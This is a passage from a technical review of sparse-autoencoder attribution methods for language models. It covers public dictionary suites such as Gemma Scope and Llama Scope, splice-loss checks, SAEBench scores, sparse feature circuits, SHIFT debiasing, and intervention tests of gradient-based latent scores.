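An attribution score can accurately measure the effect of its stated edit without fully establishing the latent's role in a behaviour. Guo and colleagues state that attribution does not determine whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or the only mechanism behind it.

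Patching experiments can test whether an activation is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, depending on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, where it behaves as expected, and inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary. In denoising, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts an activation from the clean one. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient, given everything else on the corrupted run.

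Noising and denoising give different results when latents back each other up or depend on each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this with logic gates. If either of two latents is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), removing one changes nothing, so only denoising finds them. If the answer needs both latents (an AND gate), restoring one has no effect, and only noising finds them. A first-order score also depends on the direction, because it uses the gradient from one of the two runs. The score can be near zero on the clean run of an OR gate, even for two latents that together produce the whole answer.

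Calling a latent the sole mechanism is a stronger claim still, and adding up attribution scores doesn't establish it. Suppose a latent in layer 5 switches on a latent in layer 10, which raises the logit difference by 2. Ablating either one lowers the difference by 2, so each has an attribution of 2, although their combined effect is also 2. A researcher who found only the later latent could measure its effect accurately and call it the cause of the answer, without knowing that the earlier latent had switched it on. To find that out, they would have to ablate the earlier latent and see whether the later one switched off.

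## The public suites and how attribution is run on them

One backward pass scores every latent of an SAE, but someone has to train the SAE first. Researchers often avoid training their own by using a public suite, a released set of SAEs or transcoders covering many layers of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

### The main releases

One of the earliest suites was trained on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) presents 12 SAEs, one for the residual stream at each layer. L0 rises from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth, but later layers don't necessarily represent more features at once. Activations grow with depth. The reconstruction term grows with their square, while Bloom's sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to them, so the same coefficient enforces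 sparsity less strongly in later layers.

Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 2 was much larger than earlier ones. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different L0s. They cover every layer of the 2B and 9B models and three layers of the 27B model (the numbers are billions of parameters). Lieberum and colleagues trained each of the narrowest SAEs (about 16,000 latents) on 4 billion tokens, each of the widest (about a million latents) on 16 billion, and each of the others on 8 billion.

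In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did the same for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model. They trained 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four training positions and two widths. They trained with TopK and then replaced the fixed $K$ with a threshold, so that $K$ latents are active per token on average, rather than exactly $K$ on every token. A latent therefore no longer drops out merely because others are stronger.

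Gemma Scope 2, from McDougall and colleagues, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs and transcoders with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, have a wider choice, with up to a million latents on the residual stream and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. The suite also has several things that the first Gemma Scope lacked or had only in part:

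- The transcoders come with and without a skip connection, a learned linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output. The map takes care of whatever the MLP does linearly and leaves the rest to the latents.
- The 270M and 1B models have cross-layer transcoders. A latent in one of these can contribute to the outputs of many MLPs, so a feature that persists through ten layers can be one latent instead of ten. On a prompt for the 1B model, graphs built from them needed fewer latents than graphs from ordinary transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the output.
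- Every dictionary has a version for the chat-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues took the finished base-model dictionary and continued training it on conversations, with user prompts from public datasets and replies from Gemma.
- At the four layers, they repeated the training with other random seeds for one combination of width and L0, which lets users check whether a latent depends on the random starting weights.

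Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models followed in 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, six of them base models and one, Qwen3.5-27B, instruction-tuned. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. When the paper appeared in June, they planned to release the weights in the following months.

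| Suite | Models | Sites | Latents per dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAEs | GPT-2 Small | Residual stream, every layer | 24,576 | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders on 2B | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens resembling Gemma 1's pretraining text |
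| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders; some multi-layer dictionaries | 16,000 to 1 million | Text resembling Gemma 3's pretraining text; conversations for the chat versions |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | Alibaba's in-house pretraining text |
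| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; layers 0 to 8 of 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; residual stream only on 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 (on 1.7B) | FineWeb-Edu |

There are also many smaller releases. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss by mid-2026. Some of these releases cover a single layer. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides a dictionary of 131,000 latents for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B, and the company Goodfire has released an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. An SAE at one layer is enough to attribute an output to latents at that layer, but not to trace how latents at earlier layers produced those at later layers. For tracing, researchers mostly want transcoders at every layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists open sets for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. *Latent Planning Emerges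 with Scale* (2026) uses a per-layer set for Qwen3 with 163,840 latents at each layer.

### What a suite saves and what it fixes

A single SAE for a small model is cheap to train. Bloom's earlier, slower runs on GPT-2 Small took about 20 hours and might have cost about $10 each, and the improved method took three hours. Few people can afford full coverage of a larger model. Lieberum and colleagues used over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025).

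A shared suite also gives each latent a permanent index. If a paper reports that latent 6159 of a particular SAE promotes Chinese text, anyone can load that SAE and test the claim on other prompts. They can't do this with a privately trained SAE, because another training run will number its latents differently and may not find the same ones.

Using a public suite means accepting choices that other people made, such as the hook site, the exact point in the model where the SAE reads its activations. The layer number alone doesn't identify this point. The layer 6 SAE in Bloom's *gpt2-small · 6-res-jb* reads the residual stream before block 6, while the residual-stream SAEs in the Gemma suites read it after the block of the same number. The attention SAEs in the Gemma suites read the combined output of the attention heads before the attention layer's final linear map. Their decoder directions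 are therefore not in the residual stream, and multiplying them by the unembedding matrix gives a meaningless result.

Users of a public suite can choose only from the widths and L0 values it offers. If the model uses a feature that is too rare for any of the suite's dictionaries to include, attribution will credit its effect to other latents or leave it in the error. The training text also limits what the dictionaries include. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several kinds of text, and splicing them in did the least damage on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did worst on Europarl because the training text was mostly English. The suite is therefore probably weakest for work such as studying how Gemma 2 translates Finnish.

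The choice of suite also determines the model, so the results support claims only about that open model. The encoder takes vectors from one layer of one set of weights, and outsiders can't record such vectors from a closed model. Even if they could, the vectors might have a different length, and there would be no reason to assume that the same direction meant the same thing. An experiment with Gemma Scope 2 may suggest something to look for in Gemini, Google's commercial model, but someone with access to Gemini's internals would have to check.

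### The tools

SAELens is a Python library for training SAEs and loading released ones. To load one, you give the name of a release and the name of an SAE within it. On its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, Google recommends a dictionary of 64,000 or 256,000 latents with an L0 between 30 and 60 for most uses of Gemma Scope 2.

Neuronpedia requires no code. Each latent has a page with the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and many of the SAEs have evaluation scores. The site helps in forming a guess about a latent, but the strongest examples can mislead readers about its weaker activations, as happened with the Arabic latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

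*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for building graphs that connect latents across layers. Like the linear graphs of Ge and colleagues, its graphs use transcoders and frozen attention patterns, so the direct effects between latents are exact. By default, the library explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those make up 95% of the probability. It also accepts a difference of logits as the target. The user prunes the graph, groups similar latents and tests the explanation by setting chosen latents to new values.

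Hanna and colleagues ran the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia, version 0.3.1 added support for Gemma 3 and can be adapted to any model in Transformers, a widely used library of open models. Building a graph still requires a set of transcoders, and the graphs often miss latents that affect attention.

### Running one attribution

Hanna and colleagues show a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The keys on the cabinet". This prompt is also a good example for a simpler analysis at one layer. The correct verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would predict "is". The target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the matched prompt is "The key on the cabinet". The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

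A researcher would need a few hundred such pairs with different nouns and prepositions, because a latent that scores highly on one pair may respond to keys or cabinets instead of plural subjects. It is best to split the pairs at random before looking at any latents, then use one half to choose latents and the other to test them.

Layer 12 is a good place to start, because Gemma Scope has residual-stream SAEs of seven widths at that layer, from about 16,000 latents to about a million. The SAE has to match the exact version of the model, base or chat, and this is worth checking in the configuration file because the documentation can be wrong. The page for Google's 4B chat model describes one folder as containing SAEs for the 270M base model, evidently a copying error. The code example on the same page requests layer 12, although the four layers in that folder should be 9, 17, 22 and 29.

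Preprocessing can also go wrong without an error message. Some libraries subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it. McDougall and colleagues fold this step into the encoder's weights after training, so code that subtracts the bias again will give wrong activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 need further steps, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as subtracting the mean, normalizing the vector and then subtracting the decoder bias. To avoid such mistakes, Li loaded each SAE on the model named in its documentation and copied the arithmetic of the library used to train that SAE.

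Several suites also leave some positions out of training. The Gemma suites and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope drops extremely large activations, which occur most often at the first token, but doesn't specify the threshold. Latent activations are unreliable at these positions, which are safer to leave out of the attribution.

#### Reading the splice loss

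Before using the SAE, the researcher should check how much damage it does. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives three losses for the narrowest SAE at this layer:

| What the later layers receive | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| The original activation | 2.94 |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 3.05 |
| Nothing, because the activation is ablated | 12.44 |

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. An increase of 0.11 means that the geometric mean of this probability fell by about 10%, since $e^{-0.11}$ is about 0.90.

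The same page has a score of 0.99 for preserved performance, which is the share of the gap between the ablated and the original model that the SAE recovers:

$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.99$$

This nearly perfect score comes from comparing the SAE with an extremely weak baseline. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of $\ln 256{,}000$, or about 12.45, so the ablated model does no better than chance. An SAE that raised the loss by 1, which would cut the probability of the correct token by almost two thirds, would still score 0.89. The increase in loss is more informative than the score.

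Both are averages over 128-token passages from the Pile, a large mixed text dataset. They could be much better or worse for sentences about keys and cabinets. Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens, so a dictionary may show less error on a five-word prompt than on a long conversation.

The researcher should therefore repeat the splice on the prompts in the study and measure the target as well as the loss. If the preference for "are" is 3.0 in the original model and 1.2 in the spliced model, more than half of it is lost with the error, and a list of latents can't fully explain it, whatever the average loss on the Pile.

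#### Scoring and choosing the latents

If the SAE passes, the next step is to run the model with the error added back and compute the gradient of the target at layer 12. Each latent's score at each position is the first-order estimate, with its value on the matched prompt as the baseline. Write $x$ for the activation on "The keys on the cabinet" and $x^c$ for the activation at the same position on the matched prompt, and use the same superscript for the latents and the error. Because the decoder bias cancels,

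$$\nabla m\cdot(x - x^c) = \sum_i (f_i - f_i^c)\,(\nabla m\cdot d_i) + \nabla m\cdot(e - e^c)$$

The left side is the first-order effect of the whole difference at that position, the sum contains the latents' scores, and the last term is the error's contribution. The equation holds exactly, so it can be used to test the code. It also gives the error's share of the effect. If that share is large, a wider SAE or another layer may be a better choice.

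The researcher then averages the scores over the first half of the prompts and keeps, say, the top ten latents at each position. The averages for these ten will be too high because the researcher used the same prompts to choose them. If 10,000 latents had no real effect and their average scores were independent noise, the highest average would typically be nearly four standard deviations above zero, which would look like a strong effect.

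Some researchers choose latents by their activations instead. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team examined an English answer into which a model had mixed Chinese. They ranked the latents by activation and found a strongly active one for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. This is decent evidence about what caused the Chinese in that answer, although the latent was found and tested on the same response.

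He, Wang and colleagues used different data to find and to test latents that make Qwen3 refuse a request. They found candidates using one invented exchange, in which a user asks how to break into a computer and the assistant declines, then tested them on three datasets. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". If the steered model apologized and then answered the question, the response would still count, so it would be worth reading a sample of the responses.

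#### Testing on other prompts

On the second half of the prompts, the researcher sets each chosen latent to its value on the matched prompt and runs the rest of the model, keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error fixed. The measured effect is the resulting drop in the target. If the attribution is faithful, the measured effects should match the attribution scores in both size and order.

Editing random latents as a control shows how much of a chosen latent's effect would come from any edit of the same size. The random latents should be active at the same positions as the chosen one, because nearly all latents in the dictionary are inactive on any given token, and setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing. Their activations should also change by similar amounts. In Gemma Scope this matches the size of the edits, because every decoder direction has length 1 and the change in activation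 therefore equals the length of the vector added or removed. With 99 random latents, a chosen latent with no special effect would have a larger effect than all of them about one time in 100.

Steering tests the opposite direction by raising the latent on "The key on the cabinet" to its value on the plural prompt and checking whether the model moves towards "are". This is more convincing than using a large multiple that happens to work, because the value occurs naturally. A latent for plural subjects should also shift the model from "was" to "were" and from "has" to "have", and it should do little where no verb is expected. If it raises only "are", it may be a latent for that word.

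The last step is to repeat the analysis with another SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B the researcher can change the width or L0, and Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs trained with extra seeds. The new SAE may have no single latent that matches the original latent. For example, a latent for plural subjects may split into one for people and another for objects. It is then fairer to compare the combined effect of the latents that fire on plural subjects than the effect of the best match alone. If the result appears at only one width, it is safest to treat it as a finding about that SAE rather than about the model.

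### What the reconstruction error hides

The layer 12 SAE raises the loss by only 0.11 but explains just 75% of the variance in the activations. Neuronpedia lists a mean squared error of 1.54 per entry of the activation vector, which has 2,304 entries, so the error vector is about 60 units long. The activation is 149 units long on average. About 80 latents are active on a typical token, and if they contributed equally and at right angles to one another, each would add a vector about 15 units long. By this crude calculation, the error is roughly four times as long as a typical latent's contribution.

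Papers also define explained variance differently. Lieberum and colleagues compare the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. He, Shu and colleagues divide the error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the average, which gives a higher figure whenever the average is far from zero. With Neuronpedia's numbers, the second definition would give about 84% instead of 75% for the same SAE.

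A smaller reconstruction error can also raise the model's loss more than a larger one. In Bloom's suite, the SAE at layer 3 leaves 3% of the variance unexplained and raises GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to 3.48, while the SAE at layer 9 leaves 8% unexplained but raises the loss only to 3.45. He, Wang and colleagues found that allowing more active latents on Qwen3 1.7B made little difference to explained variance but generally reduced the harm to the model's predictions. Splice loss is therefore a better measure than explained variance of how much the reconstruction error affects the model's predictions.

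But splice loss is an average over ordinary text, and many behaviours people want to explain are rare. Suppose a feature matters on one token in 10,000, and the SAE misses it so badly that the loss on those tokens rises by 5. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, which is too small to notice. An attribution on those tokens would be missing its most important entry, and you couldn't tell from the list of top latents.

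The error has structure, which makes it more worrying than random noise would be. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Features that the dictionary had not learned could explain some of this, since they would still be directions in the activation. The half that could not be predicted linearly seemed to contain fewer such features. The paper also found that larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so a wider dictionary may not help much on a prompt that a narrow one reconstructs badly.

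Attribution graphs include the errors as separate nodes. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. A researcher can follow the arrows back from the answer to an error node, but no further. Including the errors is still better than leaving them out, because without them the remaining latents would look like a complete explanation.

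### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, a set of tests by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, is meant to measure whether an SAE is useful for more than reconstruction. Neuronpedia reports its results for the layer 12 SAE.

In one test, a language model reads examples of text on which a latent fires, writes a description of what activates it, and then uses that description to pick out other examples on which the latent fires. The SAE scores 0.83. A related test measures how often latents that should detect a word's first letter fail to fire because of absorption. The SAE scores 0.08, where lower is better.

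Sparse probing measures whether a few latents contain the information needed for a task, such as identifying the topic of a news article. A classifier that uses the single best latent is right 76% of the time on average, compared with 65% for one that uses the single best entry of the raw activation. Classifiers that use all the latents or the whole activation reach 96% and 95%, respectively. The SAE therefore concentrates the information in fewer numbers but adds little that a classifier could not already get from the activation.

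Two other tests ablate latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on skewed data, such as biographies in which profession and gender nearly always go together. Ablating the latents related to gender should make the classifier rely more on profession. The score is the share of the possible improvement achieved, and it rises from 0.13 with two latents ablated to 0.41 with 50, then falls to 0.33 with 100. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents for one class and checks that the classifier for that class gets worse while the others don't. Ablating two latents has an effect of only 0.01 on the intended class. Ablating 500 has an effect of 0.41 on that class and 0.02 on the others. In this dictionary, then, the information about a class is spread over many latents.

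The unlearning test measures how well clamping latents removes dangerous biological knowledge from the chat model while leaving other abilities intact. The SAE scores 0.08, so it is of little use for this task.

These results can help someone choose between dictionaries, but they don't measure how faithful attributions are for a new target. The two closest tests ablate latents, but their target is the output of a separate classifier. A latent can carry information that such a classifier can easily use but that the model doesn't use when it chooses between "are" and "is". Only ablating the latent in the model would reveal this.

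## Intervention tests on public models

To check an attribution score, researchers change the latent and run the model again. This is slow but not difficult with a public suite, and several groups have done it. Gradient-based scores predict the effect of removing a single latent fairly well, but they are less accurate for large edits and for groups of latents. Even when a score is correct, people may still have little idea why the model gave its answer.

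### Sparse feature circuits

Much of this work goes back to Marks and colleagues, who used attribution scores to find small subnetworks they call sparse feature circuits. A circuit contains every latent or error vector whose average score on a task exceeds a threshold, along with the strongest connections between them. They built circuits for Pythia-70M with their own SAEs and for Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope. The task was to choose the right verb in four kinds of sentence. The simplest began with a phrase like "The parents". A harder one began with "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" although "managers" is closer.

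To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value over the dataset and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average preference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the preference of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with everything at its average. Marks and colleagues call this ratio the circuit's faithfulness, which differs from the faithfulness of an individual score. A circuit can recover the whole preference even if some scores are off by a factor of two, as long as the important latents pass the threshold.

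About 100 nodes recovered most of the preference in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. With circuits built from neurons instead of latents, recovering half the preference took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison somewhat favors latents because their circuits also include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector. The reverse test, which removes nodes from the model, avoids this problem. Removing a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the verb, even with all the SAE errors left in place, while the same damage took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

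The tests used new sentences, which is a strength, but covered only the later two thirds of each circuit. They left out the early layers because latents there mostly respond to particular words, and the new sentences contained different words.

The circuits that people read were smaller. For sentences like the one about the athlete, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. In these circuits, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, which lets the model carry the subject's grammatical number past the clause. Gemma also has latents that track the number of the current noun phrase until it ends. This is a sensible account of how a model might solve the problem, but each of the small circuits recovered only 21% of the preference.

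### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the scores were useful for changing a model's behaviour. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifiers' outputs matched a person's gender more often than their profession.

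Their remedy, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), starts by finding the latents that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. A person then reads about each latent on Neuronpedia and removes those that seem irrelevant to the profession, such as latents that promote words associated with women. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier's final linear layer on the same biased data. They removed 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit.

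The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in per cent. An ideal classifier would match gender 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
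| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. This is good evidence that attribution found latents that affected the classifier's predictions.

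The SHIFT result is weaker evidence that people can tell the relevant latents from the irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT chose the best latents to remove, or nearly the best, because it performed about as well as choosing them with the balanced data. But each procedure removed 55 of the same 67 latents from Pythia, so they must have had at least 43 in common. For Gemma, each removed 43, and they must have shared at least 40. Removing random latents is also a weak control, because most latents in a dictionary rarely fire on any given kind of text. Removing a random 55 of the circuit's 67 latents would have been a better control.

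The comparison with neurons is more convincing. Removing the same number of neurons worked much worse, even when they were chosen using the balanced data, because the neurons that contributed most to gender were also useful for profession.

### Predicted and measured ablations

A circuit can pass these tests even when many of its individual scores are wrong. Guo and colleagues tested individual scores on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one public SAE per model, on the residual stream at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, adding two numbers and working out who received an object in a short story. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to test them. The target was the log-probability of the correct answer.

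For each selected latent, they set its activation to zero at every position except the first, kept the reconstruction error fixed, and compared the change in the target with two predictions. The first was the first-order estimate from that prompt's gradient. The second came from a linear probe, which estimates the effect from how the target varies with the activation along the latent's direction at the final token. Their identification theorem implies that such a probe is not guaranteed to predict the effects of interventions correctly.

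This comparison covered about 43,000 prompt-latent pairs. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with the effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with the effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
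| Mean absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The sign figures make the probe look worse than it is. It gets the sign right less than half the time, which is worse than chance, because it predicts exactly zero whenever a latent is inactive at the final token, and Guo and colleagues count a zero as a miss. In 213 of the 756 latent-task pairs, the latent had a noticeable attribution but never fired at the final token.

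Guo and colleagues also tried two probes that average over all positions, which mostly avoids this problem. The probes' predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases and were typically several times too large. The gradient therefore does have an advantage, but it is smaller than the contrast between 91–97% and 17–35% suggests.

The correlations show that on GPT-2 and Llama, the gradient predicted both the direction and the size of the effects of removing a latent. On the Gemma models, it predicted well whether removing a latent would help or hurt the answer, but was mediocre at predicting by how much.

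The choice of method can matter. For example, Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues had selected latents for this task with FDFI, a method that measures each latent's importance for predicting the target while allowing for correlations between latents. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first changed the probability only to 0.353. Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both effects well. In the table's units, it predicted 0.012 for the first latent and 0.224 for the other, and the measured effects were 0.015 and 0.201.

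Guo and colleagues report that they chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required latents chosen by attribution to have done better than those chosen by FDFI. Only one combination of model and task qualified. The example illustrates the difference between the methods but shouldn't count as additional evidence for either.

### Larger edits and groups of latents

The gradient describes the effect of a small change. Removing one latent is often a small enough change for the gradient to be accurate, but steering can make a much larger one. Guo and colleagues tested several steering strengths. At each strength, they added a latent's direction at the final token in one run, subtracted it in another, and divided the difference in the target by the distance between the two steered activations.

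At the smallest edit strength, a quarter of a standard deviation, attribution predicted the response almost perfectly in all 380 cases. This is mainly a check that the gradient code works, because the typical edit changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent.

A more useful test adds the latent's maximum activation to its existing activation. Among the latents selected by FDFI, the attribution still had the right sign in about 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, but was off by more than half its own size in 4% to 24%. At five times the maximum activation, it was off by that much in 65% to 74% of cases. The stronger edits also changed the model's behaviour more often. The first token of its top answer changed in about 5% to 22% of runs at one maximum activation and 30% to 68% at five. The scores are therefore least reliable at the strengths someone is likely to use to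 change an answer.

The comparison may somewhat understate the error. Adding and subtracting the same vector cancels the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which is one of the main sources of error. Someone who steers a model only adds the vector, so that term does not cancel.

Even when the scores for individual latents are accurate, their sum can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing those latents together. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues removed two sets of ten latents. Based on the summed scores, both edits should have raised the log-probability of "Italian" (by 0.176 and 0.316 standard deviations), but both lowered it (by 0.142 and 0.066). On the same prompt, the predictions for one prominent latent from each set were close to the measured effects.

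For the full sets of selected latents, interactions between them accounted for more than half of the prediction error on Gemma 2 9B, but not on the other three models. Curvature along each latent's own direction presumably accounted for most of the remaining error.

### The same latent in different contexts

A latent's effect depends on the slope of the target along the latent's direction, and that slope can change from prompt to prompt. People often give a latent a single label such as "promotes plural verbs", but that label may not describe its effect on every prompt.

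Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 on one prompt and 0 on three others. The slope is −1 on the prompt where it fires and +1 on the rest. Its average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a contribution of +0.5. But the latent contributes −4 on the prompt where it fires and 0 on the others, which is an average of −1. The product of the averages has the wrong sign because the latent fires only on the prompt where the slope is negative.

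Guo and colleagues examined prompts that share the same task, answer and length. They split each latent's attribution into the product of its average activation and average slope, and a correction for how activation and slope vary together. The correction was larger than the product for 52% of latent-task pairs on GPT-2, 34% on Gemma 2 2B, 39% on Gemma 2 9B and 17% on Llama. Adding the correction reversed the attribution's sign for 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of pairs, respectively.

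These percentages are rough because many of the groups contained only a few prompts. After allowing for the number of tests, Guo and colleagues could distinguish the correction from zero in about half of the cases on GPT-2, but in only about one in eight on the Gemma models. Their ablations still support the same conclusion. When they replaced a prompt's own gradient with the average from the other prompts in its group, the prediction error doubled on GPT-2, nearly quadrupled on Llama, and rose by about 10% to 20% on the Gemma models. An explanation of one particular answer should therefore use the gradient from that prompt, even if the latent's average effect is already known.

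### Choosing latents by their effects

It makes sense to choose latents for steering by how they affect the model's output instead of by what makes them fire. Arad and colleagues recommend this and score latents accordingly, because many latents with a clear meaning are of little use for steering.

Wang and colleagues used a different score for the same purpose. They amplify one latent and measure the change in

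$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

which is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens. They then keep the latents for which this number changes most in either direction. The measure takes one extra run per latent and needs no gradient. It detects that a latent makes the model's prediction more or less concentrated, but not which words the latent favours, so it cannot replace attribution to a stated target.

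To measure steering, they had a language model rate each response for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response that repeats "cake" endlessly therefore scores low, however well it expresses the concept. Latents chosen with their method scored 52.5% higher on average than latents chosen with Arad and colleagues' output score. Some of this gain may come from the last step of their method, in which they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

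Interpretable latents may still be a reasonable place to start in very sparse dictionaries. Among the 15 SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 between how interpretable an SAE's latents were and how well they steered the model. The correlation was 0.18 at about 160 active latents and slightly negative at about 520, though with so few SAEs neither value is clearly different from zero.

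Guo and colleagues compared methods for selecting latents by removing sets of up to ten latents on prompts they had not used for selection. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or the size of probe coefficients. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, the average effect was 2.165 for attribution and 0.028 for probe coefficients.

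FDFI was much harder to beat. Attribution had the larger effect in 23 of the 28 combinations and on average in three of the four models, but FDFI had the larger average effect on Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over all the models, attribution's effect was larger by 0.49. The 95% interval, which Guo and colleagues adjusted for the small number of tasks, runs from −0.18 to 1.44, so the data don't establish that attribution would beat FDFI on new tasks.

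The test also favoured attribution, because it measured the size of the effect and the attribution sets were those with the largest predicted total effect. Effect size may matter to someone who wants a model to stop giving a particular answer, but they also need to measure side effects if they want everything else to stay the same.

### Methods that agree with one another

Researchers sometimes run several attribution methods and take agreement between them as a sign that the result is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small with an SAE of 32,768 latents at layer 7. They used movie reviews labelled as positive or negative, and compared three methods:

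- SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, an input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could change
- integrated gradients
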